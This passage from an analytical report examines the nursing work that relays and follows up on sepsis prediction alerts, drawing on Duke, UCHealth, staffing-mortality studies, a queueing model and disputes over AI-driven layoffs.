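That description could harm the nurses. In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, Star and Strauss warn that making work visible can bring recognition but also surveillance and rigidity. They discuss a classification of nursing tasks that researchers in Iowa compiled so that records would show what nurses do. The researchers had to decide how much detail to give about each task, because a vague entry leaves the work invisible and a detailed one lets administrators time and enforce it.

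In *Making Work Visible* (1995), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman made the related argument that a description of work is never neutral, because somebody makes it for a purpose, and that work tends to look simpler from further away. At a law firm Suchman studied, a lawyer regarded coding documents for a database as mindless, but the people who did it were using judgment about what the documents were. A manager who shared the lawyer's view and had a detailed list of the coders' steps could outsource the job.

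At Duke, a log of every call might show that a typical call lasts three minutes and that most calls lead to no change in treatment. A manager could reasonably conclude that a clerk could make the calls from a script. The log would not show the ten minutes the nurse spent reading the chart, or that the physician listened because the last call had been useful. If the hospital then set a target of calling within 15 minutes, nurses would stop waiting for the lactate result, whether or not waiting was wise. If the log also recorded each time physicians disagreed, those who already feared lawsuits would have another reason to worry.

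These risks are serious, but they are a stronger reason to avoid recording technique than to avoid recording the function. McLeod and Randle's performance standard covers who acts, how fast and what counts as success. A hospital could write one for relaying alerts without prescribing how to open the conversation or when to let a physician finish a procedure. INERIS gives a reason to leave those choices to the nurse, which is that people always have to interpret safety rules and adjust them to the situation. The hospital could promise to send a nurse's reasons for deferring an alert to the people who maintain the model and not to the nurse's manager, though it might find that promise hard to keep after a death.

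Even a brief description of the function lets a budget committee identify the work and cut it, as Star and Strauss would expect, but if there is no description, the committee may cut the work without knowing that it exists. Duke's sheet, which already lists conditions for stopping use of the model, could prevent that by adding the case where no nurse is available to act on the model's alerts.

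## What happens when staff are cut or the workflow is redesigned

No published study appears to describe a hospital that kept its sepsis model but cut, merged or automated the job of the nurse who handled the alerts. Hospitals have cut similar jobs, but the reports of those cuts do not include patient outcomes.

The most reliable indirect evidence concerns nurse staffing in general. Queensland, Australia, required some hospitals to meet minimum staffing levels, which let researchers compare them with similar hospitals that had no such requirement. Evidence from UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, is more directly relevant because the group moved sepsis alerts from bedside staff to remote nurses, but nearly all the figures come from UCHealth itself. Alert counts from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic show how quickly the workload can exceed what staff can handle, but not how this affected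 patients. Comparisons of hospitals that happen to have many or few nurses are weaker evidence because those hospitals also differ in other ways, and a small study of monitors on a surgical unit is weaker still. News of layoffs is evidence of what managers decided, but not of the effects.

### Cuts to similar jobs, and a hospital group that did the opposite

The nearest thing to a direct test of cutting such staff is under way in Ohio. Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center is phasing out dozens of telemetry technicians, who watch patients' heart rhythms and notify staff in an emergency, according to *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026). New technology will send the data directly to caregivers instead.

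A hospital spokesperson said the change would "bring critical information closer to the bedside". Wilkins warns that it could worsen nurses' fatigue with false alarms. Both may be right, since a nurse might learn of a dangerous rhythm a minute sooner but also be alerted to every loose electrode. The hospital could find out which effect matters more by comparing how fast nurses responded to true alarms before and after the technicians left. The comparison would reveal more about filtering alarms than about persuasion, because a technician who reports a dangerous rhythm rarely has to convince a physician that it is real.

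Virginia Mason Franciscan Health, in Washington State, gave notice that it would lay off 116 workers in virtual health services, according to KFF Health News' *3 Health Care Companies To Lay Off Hundreds Of Workers*. It is unclear whether any of them screened alerts, but the cut shows that giving remote work its own visible department doesn't protect it from layoffs.

UCHealth first sent alerts from Epic's sepsis model and other tools to the doctors and nurses at the bedside. The Colorado Sun (2023) reports that in a three-month pilot, staff caught sepsis no earlier than before. They said they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick and found it hard to think about who might become sick in 12 hours. UCHealth then sent the alerts to intensive care nurses in an office building in Aurora, because making the model less sensitive would have caused it to miss more patients. Each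 of these nurses watches up to 500 patients. They can read the chart and look into the room by camera, and they contact bedside staff when they think an alert needs action.

UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* credits this human filter with a 30-fold improvement in accuracy. More than half of the patients the nurses pass on can now be expected to deteriorate within 12 hours. If "accuracy" here means positive predictive value (PPV), only about one in 60 of the machine's alerts was right. UCHealth also reports that time to antibiotics fell from 94 minutes to 45, while Becker's Hospital Review's *UCHealth expands virtual sepsis monitoring* reports a drop from 90 minutes to 27.

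These figures have no comparison group, and UCHealth's estimates of lives saved each year range from 211 to more than 1,000, partly because they cover different tools. Epic has also revised its model since the pilot. The account of the failed pilot is more believable than the account of the later success, because UCHealth had little reason to publicize a failure. If UCHealth closed its remote centre and sent the alerts to bedside staff again, it might well repeat the pilot's poor results.

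### Nurse staffing and deaths

Patients with sepsis are more likely to die in hospitals where each nurse has more patients. In US Medicare data from 2017, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 12% higher odds of dying in hospital and 7% higher odds of dying within 60 days. Hospitals that complied better with the sepsis bundle also had fewer deaths in hospital, but the difference was much smaller.

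Such comparisons can't show that extra nurses caused the better results, because hospitals that can afford more nurses can usually also afford better equipment and more specialists. Some of the differences are too large to be the effect of nurses alone. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* covers 183,085 patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia. Patients whose wards had more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed were 59% less likely to die than the others. The average ward had only 65.5% of the hours it needed, so the well-covered patients were on unusual wards and probably differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully measure.

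The Queensland study avoids much of this problem. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to meet minimum ratios from 2016 with 28 that did not. Two years later, the odds of death within 30 days had fallen by 11% at the hospitals with required ratios and had changed little at the others (7% higher, with a confidence interval from 3% lower to 17% higher). Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

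The patients were on medical and surgical wards, and most would not have had sepsis. The law also added nurses, and removing them may not have an equal and opposite effect. Still, a hospital that expects to save money by cutting ward nurses has to explain why its results would differ from Queensland's.

None of this research measures the work of a nurse who handles alerts. *Association of Registered Nurse Staffing With Mortality Risk of Medicare Beneficiaries*, for example, calculates staffing by multiplying the number of full-time registered nurses by 1,768 hours a year and dividing by the number of patient days. Moving a nurse from the alerts to a ward would not change this figure. Abolishing the post would lower it only slightly, because a post staffed day and night provides 24 nursing hours a day, or about two minutes per patient in a hospital with 700 patients.

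The staffing studies are therefore evidence against employing fewer nurses overall, but they don't show that this particular post should be kept. They suggest that moving the nurse's hours to an overstretched ward would benefit patients there, and the hospital would have to weigh that benefit against the calls the nurse would no longer make.

### One nurse and a queue of alerts

A simple model from queueing theory shows why one harmless cut tells a manager little about the next. One nurse takes alerts in the order they arrive and spends ten minutes on each on average, so the nurse can handle six an hour. The alerts arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random. The average time from an alert's arrival until the nurse has finished with it is then

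average hours to completion = 1 / (alerts the nurse can handle per hour − alerts that arrive per hour)

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the nurse is busy | Average time to completion | Alerts that take over two hours | Alerts that take over three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 14% | 5% |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 37% | 22% |

Even in the last row, the nurse has some idle time. Alerts still pile up because the nurse can't use ten quiet minutes at three o'clock to handle four alerts that arrive together at five. A busier nurse also has fewer quiet spells to catch up in.

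The sepsis bundle allows three hours for the first tests and antibiotics. If the clock starts with the alert and emergency staff need an hour after the nurse's call to draw blood and give the antibiotics, they will miss the deadline whenever the call comes more than two hours after the alert. That happens with one alert in 50 when four alerts arrive an hour, and with more than one in three when 5.5 arrive.

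A staffing cut lowers the other number in the formula, how many alerts a nurse can handle an hour. If a nurse at a hospital with four alerts an hour takes on an extra duty that uses six minutes of every hour, capacity falls from 6 alerts an hour to 5.4, and the average time rises from 30 minutes to 43. Nobody is likely to notice that increase. A second duty of the same size raises the average to 75 minutes, and a third raises it to five hours. A manager who checked the results after the first duty was added would see only 13 extra minutes and might reasonably add the other two.

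Spare capacity also determines how fast a nurse recovers from an interruption. If a nurse spends an hour at a cardiac arrest while alerts arrive at four an hour, four are waiting afterwards, and clearing the backlog takes about two hours. If alerts arrive at 5.5 an hour, clearing it takes about 11 hours, almost a whole shift.

Real nurses do better than the model in some ways, because they can take the sickest patients first and group their calls. They can also hurry. If a nurse reads each chart for three minutes instead of six, the queue will stay short and response times will look good, but the nurse will miss more of the notes that explain a false alarm. In other ways the model understates delays, because real alerts arrive in bunches. At UCHealth, some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and typed them in at the end of the shift. This led to a wave of alerts,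 some hours late.

Duke was far from the steep part of this curve, with about 21 flagged patients a day, or fewer than one an hour. Its team had agreed on a ceiling of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. But if each patient took 20 minutes, including follow-up, a nurse could handle only three an hour, and at the ceiling the queue would grow by one patient every hour until alerts slowed.

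### Alerts during the pandemic

Demands on staff can also rise without staff cuts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around the time each health system admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Between three weeks before that date and three weeks after, the number of patients in the 24 hospitals fell by 35%, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but the number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The remaining patients were sicker, and the share who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

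In the queue example, a 43% rise in alerts, from four an hour to 5.7, increases the average time before an alert is dealt with from half an hour to more than three and a half hours. Two weeks later the hospitals had 1,504 alerts a day, 58% more than at the start. In the example, that rise would mean 6.3 alerts an hour for a nurse who can handle six, so the queue would never clear. A manager who set staffing by the number of patients would have expected a third less work and might have sent the nurse elsewhere.

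In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported getting too many. This was the reverse of a staffing cut, because the hospital kept the staff and removed the tool. Wong and colleagues did not assess how many of the alerts were correct, and they point out that even correct ones can be disruptive when staff are short. The pause may have left some patients without an early warning, or it may have given nurses time for patients they already knew were deteriorating.

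### Two alerts a week, and nearly two hours to answer

Alerts can go unanswered for hours even when there are few of them. At West Middlesex University Hospital in London, surgical patients wore a chest patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and nurses received alerts on mobile devices. *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* (Iqbal, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) reports 78 alerts in about ten months, roughly two a week. Staff acknowledged them after a median of 111 minutes, and the slowest response took nearly 36 hours.

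The study counts 58 of the 78 alerts as "actioned", but for 13 of those, staff recorded taking no action. For another eight, they reattached the electrodes. The remaining 37, fewer than half of the 78 alerts, led staff to examine the patient, repeat the measurements, call a senior colleague or, in five cases, start sepsis treatment.

Staff said poor staffing and a sudden change in workflow were barriers. With two alerts a week, the nurses can't have had a backlog of alerts, so each one must have waited while they did other work. False alarms probably contributed, since none of the 36 breathing-rate alerts in the breakdown led to a call to a senior clinician. The patches made no clear difference to patients' outcomes, but only 141 patients had active alerts, and the pandemic ended the study early.

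Pan, Dowding and colleagues (2026), in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, reviewed 35 studies of ward monitors and found that only 29% examined what made the devices hard to use. They are fairly positive about the devices, which may save time and reduce transfers to intensive care, but they list alarm fatigue and poor fit with the workflow among the remaining problems.

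### What fails, and what a dashboard would show

Duke's team built a web page to monitor the model, showing daily and weekly counts and averages of its input data and scores. A page like this is good at catching a broken data feed. For example, if a laboratory renamed its lactate test, the count of lactate results would drop to zero. But the page doesn't show what anyone did with a score.

When nurses no longer filter alerts, physicians start to receive the weak ones too. Patients are not harmed at first, but over some weeks physicians learn that most alerts are wrong and stop reading them. The harm comes later, when a correct alert goes unread. The model's PPV on the dashboard stays the same throughout, although the PPV of the alerts that physicians see has fallen.

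If staff stop relaying alerts, the system fails immediately, because a red card appears and nobody phones the physician. The harm falls on patients the physician has overlooked, since the others are already being treated. The model's scores still look normal. If the hospital judges accuracy by criteria that include a blood culture, as Duke did, the model may even appear to get worse, because physicians order fewer cultures when nobody prompts them. Engineers might then spend a month retraining a model that doesn't need it.

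The loss of follow-up is the hardest to notice because each record looks reasonable on its own. The model flagged the patient, the physician agreed, and the order is in the chart. Only someone who compares the time of the order with the time of the dose will find that the antibiotic was two hours late.

Duke's governance committee had better information than the model page, but its weekly reports could still be misleading. Sendak and colleagues list four measures of compliance with the three-hour bundle, all covering only patients the nurse had moved to the Treatment list. For example, if a nurse moves 80 of 100 septic patients to that list and 60 of them get the whole bundle on time, compliance is 75%. If the hospital then cuts the nurse's hours, and only the 40 most obvious cases reach the list, 34 of which get the bundle on time, reported compliance rises to 85%, while the number of patients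 on the list with complete care falls from 60 to 34. The same report also gave the number of patients moved to Treatment and how long they had waited on the Triage list, so a careful reader would notice the problem, but a manager who looked only at the compliance figure would think care had improved.

Cutting bedside staff can deprive a model of data it needs. Sepsis Watch relied on data that nurses had verified, so it could not use vital signs that a nurse had only written on their arm. CONCERN, an early warning system built on nurses' records, is more vulnerable to staff cuts because it treats extra visits at unusual hours as one sign of trouble, according to NVIDIA. A worried nurse with nine patients instead of four may not have time for an extra visit at 3 a.m., and the software will then rate the patient as lower risk. A dashboard that counts inputs might reveal the problem if someone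 interprets a fall in visits as a sign of short staffing rather than healthier patients.

### Removing the work or removing the need for it

Some redesigns remove work that nobody needs, while others prevent staff from doing work that is still needed. Work is still needed if a patient would benefit from someone doing it.

Duke made several changes that pass this test, at least in part. Sandhu and colleagues report that after the interviews with nurses and physicians, the team stopped requiring nurses to phone about patients whose physicians had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. Those calls told physicians nothing new, and dropping them helps keep physicians from losing patience with the calls that matter.

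The change left staff with some work. The new rule replaced a phone call with a judgment, because a nurse has to read the chart to decide whether a physician has "clearly" ruled out sepsis. Someone still has to check that a physician who has started treatment finishes it. A hospital that copied the new rule but dropped the follow-up would lose the part of the work that Duke's clinicians thought most necessary.

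Duke decided to have the rapid response team (RRT) nurse call the bedside nurse directly instead of through a charge nurse. This is the one documented case there of removing an intermediary, and it was an improvement. The charge nurse had only passed on a message, whereas the RRT nurse had read the chart and could answer questions. A hospital loses little by removing an intermediary who adds delay but no information or judgment.

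A small change to the screen also saved work. At first the application marked tests and drugs only when staff had completed them, but from January 2019 it also marked those that a physician had ordered. When an antibiotic is missing, the nurse should phone the physician if nobody has ordered it, and contact the bedside nurse if it was ordered but not given. With the new mark, the nurse could see which had happened without searching the chart. The nurses had also made their own standard paper form to use beside the tablet. The designers added some of its functions to the application without trying to abolish the form. They allowed comments on every patient and raised the limit from 80 characters to 200.

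Software can now do some of the filtering. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in San Diego added a large language model to COMPOSER, their sepsis model. When COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five likeliest explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Very high scores trigger an alert regardless. In six weeks of live use with 754 patients, the PPV was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions caught 70.8% of the septic patients.

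This does what the Duke nurses did when they looked in the notes for another explanation. It would also shorten the queue. With the same number of true alerts and far fewer false ones, alerts would fall from 5.5 an hour to about 2.4, and the average time would fall from two hours to 17 minutes. The gain would be somewhat smaller in practice, because the remaining alerts would be the harder ones. The researchers used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that was far behind the best by 2026, so newer systems could probably filter better.

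Filtering too strictly could remove useful alerts. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert appeared. These patients did not have sepsis, but a physician might have wanted to hear about them. The study measured accuracy, not whether patients got treatment sooner, and a nurse still received the alert and had to decide whether to tell the physician.

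The alert went to a nurse because this kind of pop-up appears only when someone has the patient's chart open. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* explains that nurses open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and not open a given patient's chart for some time. If a hospital removed the nurse and redirected the pop-up to the physician, the alert could arrive late or not at all.

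Two other hospital groups changed who may act on an alert. At UCHealth, a physician at the remote centre can start the sepsis bundle in place of the bedside team, according to Healthcare Innovation. This removes much of the need for the persuasion that took up so much of the Duke nurses' effort, but a physician who has not examined the patient then takes on the risk of treating a false alarm. At RWJBarnabas, the software notifies the rapid response team automatically. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* adds that the group first refined how and when to send alerts at one hospital, and reserved automatic notices for patients at the highest risk. Nobody has to phone the team, but the team has more patients to see, as Cheng confirms. The group introduced the notices together with training and monitoring, so its lower mortality isn't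 evidence that it is harmless to remove the person who passes on the alert.

Ochsner Health screens patients with a predictive model and a checklist in the electronic health record (EHR). *Alert to Action* presents this as a way for small hospitals to screen everyone "without the need to invest in additional staff". That is plausible for the screening itself, which nurses would otherwise do by hand at each bedside. But a nurse and a physician still have to respond to each positive result, and screening everyone will produce more positive results.

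### Virtual nurses and AI agents

In one kind of virtual nursing, a nurse on a video screen does routine work that bedside staff would otherwise do. UNC (2025) describes a study of 28,000 hospital stays at two East Coast hospitals, one of which had such a programme. Its remote nurses admitted patients, checked their identity, taught them about their condition and went through discharge instructions. This work doesn't replace a nurse who handles alerts, but it could give bedside nurses more time to respond to them. Results for virtual nursing in general are not settled, and Penn LDI describes the findings of one of the largest studies so far, led by K. Jane Muir, as mixed.

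In the other job, remote staff watch data and alert bedside staff, as at UCHealth and in Kaiser's programme. The American Hospital Association (2026) argues that central monitoring speeds up the response to emergencies and takes manual monitoring off floor staff, which could reduce burnout and alarm fatigue. This keeps the intermediary but moves them further from the bedside. One remote team can cover many hospitals, so the work costs less per patient and continues when a local nurse is at a cardiac arrest. But Duke's nurses had trouble phoning strangers in the same hospital, and a remote nurse may know even less about who is in the middle of a procedure.

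Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, describe such a call from the bedside nurse's side. Their account of a night shift is fictional but assembled from the experiences of real nurses. A nurse named Susan goes to check on one patient, and a virtual nurse whose name and location she never learns interrupts to send her to another who might fall. Later she corrects errors in AI-written chart summaries. A composite can't show how common these events are, but it illustrates that a remote nurse's warning interrupts the bedside nurse yet again, and she must decide which patient to leave.

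In the same story, an AI "nurse" on a screen is supposed to make discharge easier. It can't understand a patient's accent, and the patient throws a shoe at it. Susan is left with a man who still doesn't know how to see his specialists. If the hospital had expected the AI to save her time on that discharge, it would have been wrong.

No published trial appears to have tested an AI agent that phones physicians about sepsis alerts. Such an agent could probably read the chart well enough, given a modest language model's results in San Diego. It could also make 20 calls at once, which would eliminate the nurse's queue. But calls would then queue for physicians, who can each take only one at a time.

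Persuasion would be harder to automate. Duke's physicians paid attention to the calls partly because a person was on the line, whereas they could ignore a pop-up without offending anyone. They might soon treat a synthetic voice like a pop-up, as staff in Finland treated their robot's emails. An agent would be better suited to follow-up, when the physician has already agreed and someone only has to notice that the antibiotic is late. Even then, the agent can't give the drug, and the bedside nurse who gets the reminder may be too busy to do it.

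### Unions, employers and contracts

Nurses object to these tools over both false alarms and jobs. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, describes distracting alerts and says that it is "hard to even tell when it's accurate". Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis flag that appeared while Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse responded to the flag by telling Hart to get the woman into a room immediately. Moving quickly may have been right for someone so ill, but when a flag immediately becomes an instruction, staff have little time to check it against the chart.

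National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, has said that nurses "will not accept algorithms replacing" their expertise and hands-on care. Slashdot's *Nurses Say Hospital Adoption of Half-Cooked 'AI' Is Reckless* reports both this statement and Kaiser Permanente's reply that its Advance Alert system could save more than 500 lives a year. Kaiser's results come from a programme in which nurses review every alert and examine the patient, so they support using the algorithm with nurses and can't justify replacing them.

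Nurses in New York City went on strike early in 2026. In July, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx moved to lay off 12 utilization review nurses, who check whether a patient's care meets the criteria for payment. The New York State Nurses Association said the layoffs were a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). OECD's *New York Hospital Replaces Nurses with AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, records the union's claim that the hospital had broken its contract with the union and the hospital's answer that the software is for nonclinical paperwork.

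The hospital's description may be fair, since a payment review seldom affects whether a patient gets an antibiotic within the hour. But managers could apply the same reasoning to jobs where it would be wrong. A nurse who reads charts at a screen and makes phone calls also appears to be doing paperwork, and a manager could describe most of Sepsis Watch that way.

How much the contract protects nurses is disputed. World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) calls the settlement a sellout with no meaningful protection against job losses from AI. The site is hostile to the union's leaders, who evidently believe the contract does restrict such layoffs. An arbitrator's ruling would be better evidence than either side's view.

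Other critics worry more about the profession than about jobs. Data & Society's *The Rise of AI-Supported Healthcare* concludes that systems such as Sepsis Watch "were eroding the professional norms that make good care possible". This conclusion is much more pessimistic than the institute's own 2020 report on Duke, in which nurses rebuilt working relationships around the tool. The Duke interviews show strained relations at first, but also nurses who were proud of the role and physicians who kept the final decision, so "eroding" seems too strong for that case.

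Brad Goettl, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026). Nurses who help choose a workflow can point out before launch that somebody will have to phone the physician. Ordinary job protection would not ensure that someone makes those calls. A hospital could comply with a ban on AI layoffs by keeping every nurse on the payroll, but still move the nurse who handles alerts to a ward and leave nobody to make the calls. A contract that covered the work itself would name the tasks that need a nurse, limit the number of alerts per nurse per hour, and require the hospital to pause the tool when no one is available to answer its alerts.
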